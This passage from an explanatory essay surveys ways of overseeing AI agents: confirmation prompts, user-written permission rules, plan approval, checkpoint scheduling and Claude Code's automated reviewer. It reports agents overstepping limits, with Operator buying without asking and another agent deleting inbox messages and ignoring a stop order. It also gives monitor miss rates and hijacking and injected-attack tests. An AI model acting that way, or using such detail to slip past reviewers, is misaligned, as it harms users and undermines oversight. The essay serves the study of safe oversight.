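A test of reversibility alone would miss some harms. Reading someone's private messages changes nothing on the computer, so it would pass the test, but the agent might later repeat what it read. Small actions can also add up. A hundred $40 orders cost $4,000, so the rule for ordering paper needs a monthly limit.

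### What OpenAI's agents ask people to confirm

According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI sorted the actions of its earlier agent Operator by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Operator was supposed to ask before making financial transactions, sending emails or deleting calendar events. But a journalist reported in the NZ Herald that Operator had made a purchase without asking, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards.

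Yan describes a similar failure. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction to ask first works only if the agent follows it, so it is safer for separate software to hold the action until the person answers.

OpenAI's current personal agents, called Dots, pay through a digital wallet that the company launched for some US subscribers in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the wallet keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a step such as a face or fingerprint scan.

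A $4 purchase gets the same check as a $400 one, so someone whose agent shops often could get used to the check and stop paying close attention to it. Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. A spending limit for each shop would be one way to allow that while still checking large purchases.

### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules appear to let users make fewer decisions while staying in charge. Yan tested them in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

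One group approved or refused each action. In another, a language model allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. People in the last group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
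|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a screening model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

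The rules mostly postponed decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the group's 245 cases of overreach, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The approval rate was 67% in the group with rules, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Part of the gap could arise because the most cautious people had written "never" and so saw no prompt. But this can't explain the overall result, since 60% of all overreach went ahead in the group with rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they read the prompts less carefully, though the study didn't test this. It found that people felt highly in control with all three designs, so a feeling of control is a poor guide to protection.

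When a model screened out harmless actions, people were no more likely to refuse the overreach that remained. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who saw every action. They may not have realised that overreach made up a larger share of their prompts, especially after seeing only ten.

Stricter rules would have helped with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%. In the other categories, a "never" rule would also have stopped necessary actions, such as paying for the airport ride the user had requested.

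The day was simulated and nobody's money was at risk, so people may be stricter with their own accounts. Yan also recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people he had assigned at random. Writing the rules used up much of the time saved on prompts, though a longer trial might show a clearer saving because people write the rules only once.

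Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, the software should show them which actions they would have to review. If someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could also offer a rule for that colleague alone, which the user would have to confirm.

Someone also has to translate plain-language rules into limits on specific tools. Most systems Yan reviews set permissions in technical terms, such as which tools, accounts or commands an agent may use. Yan built a classifier that assigns tools to everyday categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

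Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, "Allow payments to this supplier" stops being a sensible rule once the supplier's account number changes, even if the system applies it correctly.

### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could instead learn from a person's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what personal data they would let an imaginary assistant share with various tools. Their system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly by combining a person's own answers with those of people who had made similar choices.

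People allowed sharing in 69% of the test decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. Including choices from one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7%. With the full record, the system still shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had chosen never to share it.

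Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system decided only the cases it was most confident about, but those made up 26% of the total, so the person would have to answer the other 74%. The test also left out the answers in which people asked the assistant to check with them next time. These were more than half of all answers and may well be the hardest to predict.

A system that predicted people's decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. When the assistant requested data that people wrongly thought a task needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues' system can therefore spare people from making the same decision again, but it can't determine whether that decision was wise.

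### Approving a plan or a batch of work

An agent can also submit its whole plan for approval before it starts. Magentic-UI writes its plan in ordinary language, and the user can edit it but must accept it before the agent begins. Mozannar and colleagues found that people often added preferences the agent couldn't have inferred. The plan is easy to change at this stage because the agent hasn't done any work yet.

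A plan leaves many details open. On three of the four sets of test tasks Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, so one step could cover dozens of clicks. Agents also depart from their plans. Magentic-UI asks for approval again when it changes the plan, although three of the 12 people who tried it found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves. Approving a plan can replace prompts for its routine steps, but a payment still needs its own approval if nobody knew the price at the start.

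In grouped review, the agent finishes a piece of work and shows all the changes together. This suits the spreadsheet edits in the table, because nothing is lost if the clerk finds an error that afternoon. It is hard to decide how much work to group, because if the agent stops after every step, the clerk might as well do the task herself, but if it stops only at the end, an early error can spoil everything that follows.

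Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. People typically confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. If the person has verified everything up to step i and next checks after step j, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

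T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j that could be the first wrong one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Time to confirm the result after step j |
| P | Chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right |
| V(j) | Shortest expected time to finish from step j, with the best choice of later checks |
| F(m) | Chance that step m is the first wrong one |
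| D(m) | Time to inspect steps i + 1 to m and find the error |
| K(m) | Time to tell the agent how to correct it |
| R(m) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |

The program starts from the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier point.

For a task with only two steps, each with a chance p of being right, the formula reduces to a simple rule. An extra check after the first step saves time when

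p × c < q × r + p × q × d

where q = 1 − p, and c, r and d are the times to confirm a result, redo a step and inspect a step. If the first step is right, the check costs c but saves the person from inspecting that step again should the second go wrong. If the first step is wrong, the check saves the agent from building a second step on top of it.

In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the agent got 87.5% of steps right and took 20 seconds per step. If inspecting a step took 5 seconds, an extra check in a two-step version would have to take less than about 3.5 seconds to save time. But the real task had eight steps, so an error in the first one, found only at the end, would waste 140 seconds of later work. A much slower early check could therefore be worthwhile.

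Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the formula, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle took only about 2% less, and those with a late error took 4.5% more. Of the participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

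The comparison probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use, because every task in it contained an error. At the step accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those tasks down. The benefit also falls as agents improve. If 99% of steps were right, only about 8% of eight-step tasks would go wrong, and the formula would yield fewer checks.

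The formula also counts only time. It treats an email sent to the wrong client as a step to redo, even though nobody can take it back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The formula could then schedule checks on the reversible work in between.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

Automated review takes routine decisions away from the person. Claude Code's auto mode first sorts actions in much the same way as the table. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A language model reviews everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

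The reviewing model applies more than twenty default rules to block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or accounts, or bypass checks on shared systems. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, auto mode should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent proposes to cancel job 123, for example, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether it looked the number up or made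 it up.

Review has two stages. A quick filter, deliberately biased towards blocking, checks every action, and a slower analysis rechecks only those it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the slower analysis cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

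In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had authorised it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the model's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

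When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

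Anthropic compared sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious unrequested harm less often in auto mode. It rated severity from 0 to 10. An action the user could fully reverse, such as overwriting a temporary file, scored 0, and one as damaging as deleting rows from a live database scored at least 7. Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every level of severity it tested. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, they would lower the share of harmful ones and make auto mode look safer than it was.

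A test using hidden malicious instructions provides little evidence of how well auto mode prevents hijacking, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, only about 1 attempt in 1,100 succeeded against the latest models.

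The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is an estimate of auto mode's miss rate in daily use.

### Whether automated review should replace human judgement

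The case for automated review is that people now approve nearly every prompt, catch far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode does, and do worse as a session goes on. If so, letting software handle routine commands gives up little protection and leaves people more time to review plans and payments.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) respond to the same weakness by asking developers to support human judgement. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise a capable system get less practice at the work and gradually lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation. As a machine handles more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare failures it can't handle.

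Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own view before they see the agent's, take regular breaks and do some of the work without AI. Employers could drop output targets that reward quick approval, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

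Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people a result to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long task still under way. In their view, better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. They also doubt that training agents to behave well will make oversight unnecessary, partly because that training often depends on human ratings.

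Supporters of automated review can fairly reply that the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for declining skill doesn't show that approving routine commands maintains anyone's skills. Much of that evidence comes from people who used AI to do their work, including an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. Answering fifty prompts an hour may also contribute to fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures but don't test whether these help reviewers catch more harmful actions.

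Mitchell and colleagues' position is strongest on the decisions that automated review hands back to the user. Auto mode returns control after repeatedly blocking actions that look dangerous. By then the user may have been away for hours and has to work out what happened before deciding. Auto mode also tends to misjudge what the user authorised, which the user usually knows best. People's poor record with one-line commands doesn't show how well they would do with more informative screens, such as those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

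The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues want software to check whatever needs no judgement, and they support grouped review, limits on what agents may do alone, and a second reviewer for serious actions. Anthropic wants people to keep reviewing the most serious changes. They differ mainly over whether people will still be able to judge those cases after software has taken over the rest. An employer could test this by giving two groups of developers auto mode and only one of them regular practice at reviewing. Months later, it could compare the share of harmful actions missed by auto mode that each group catches.
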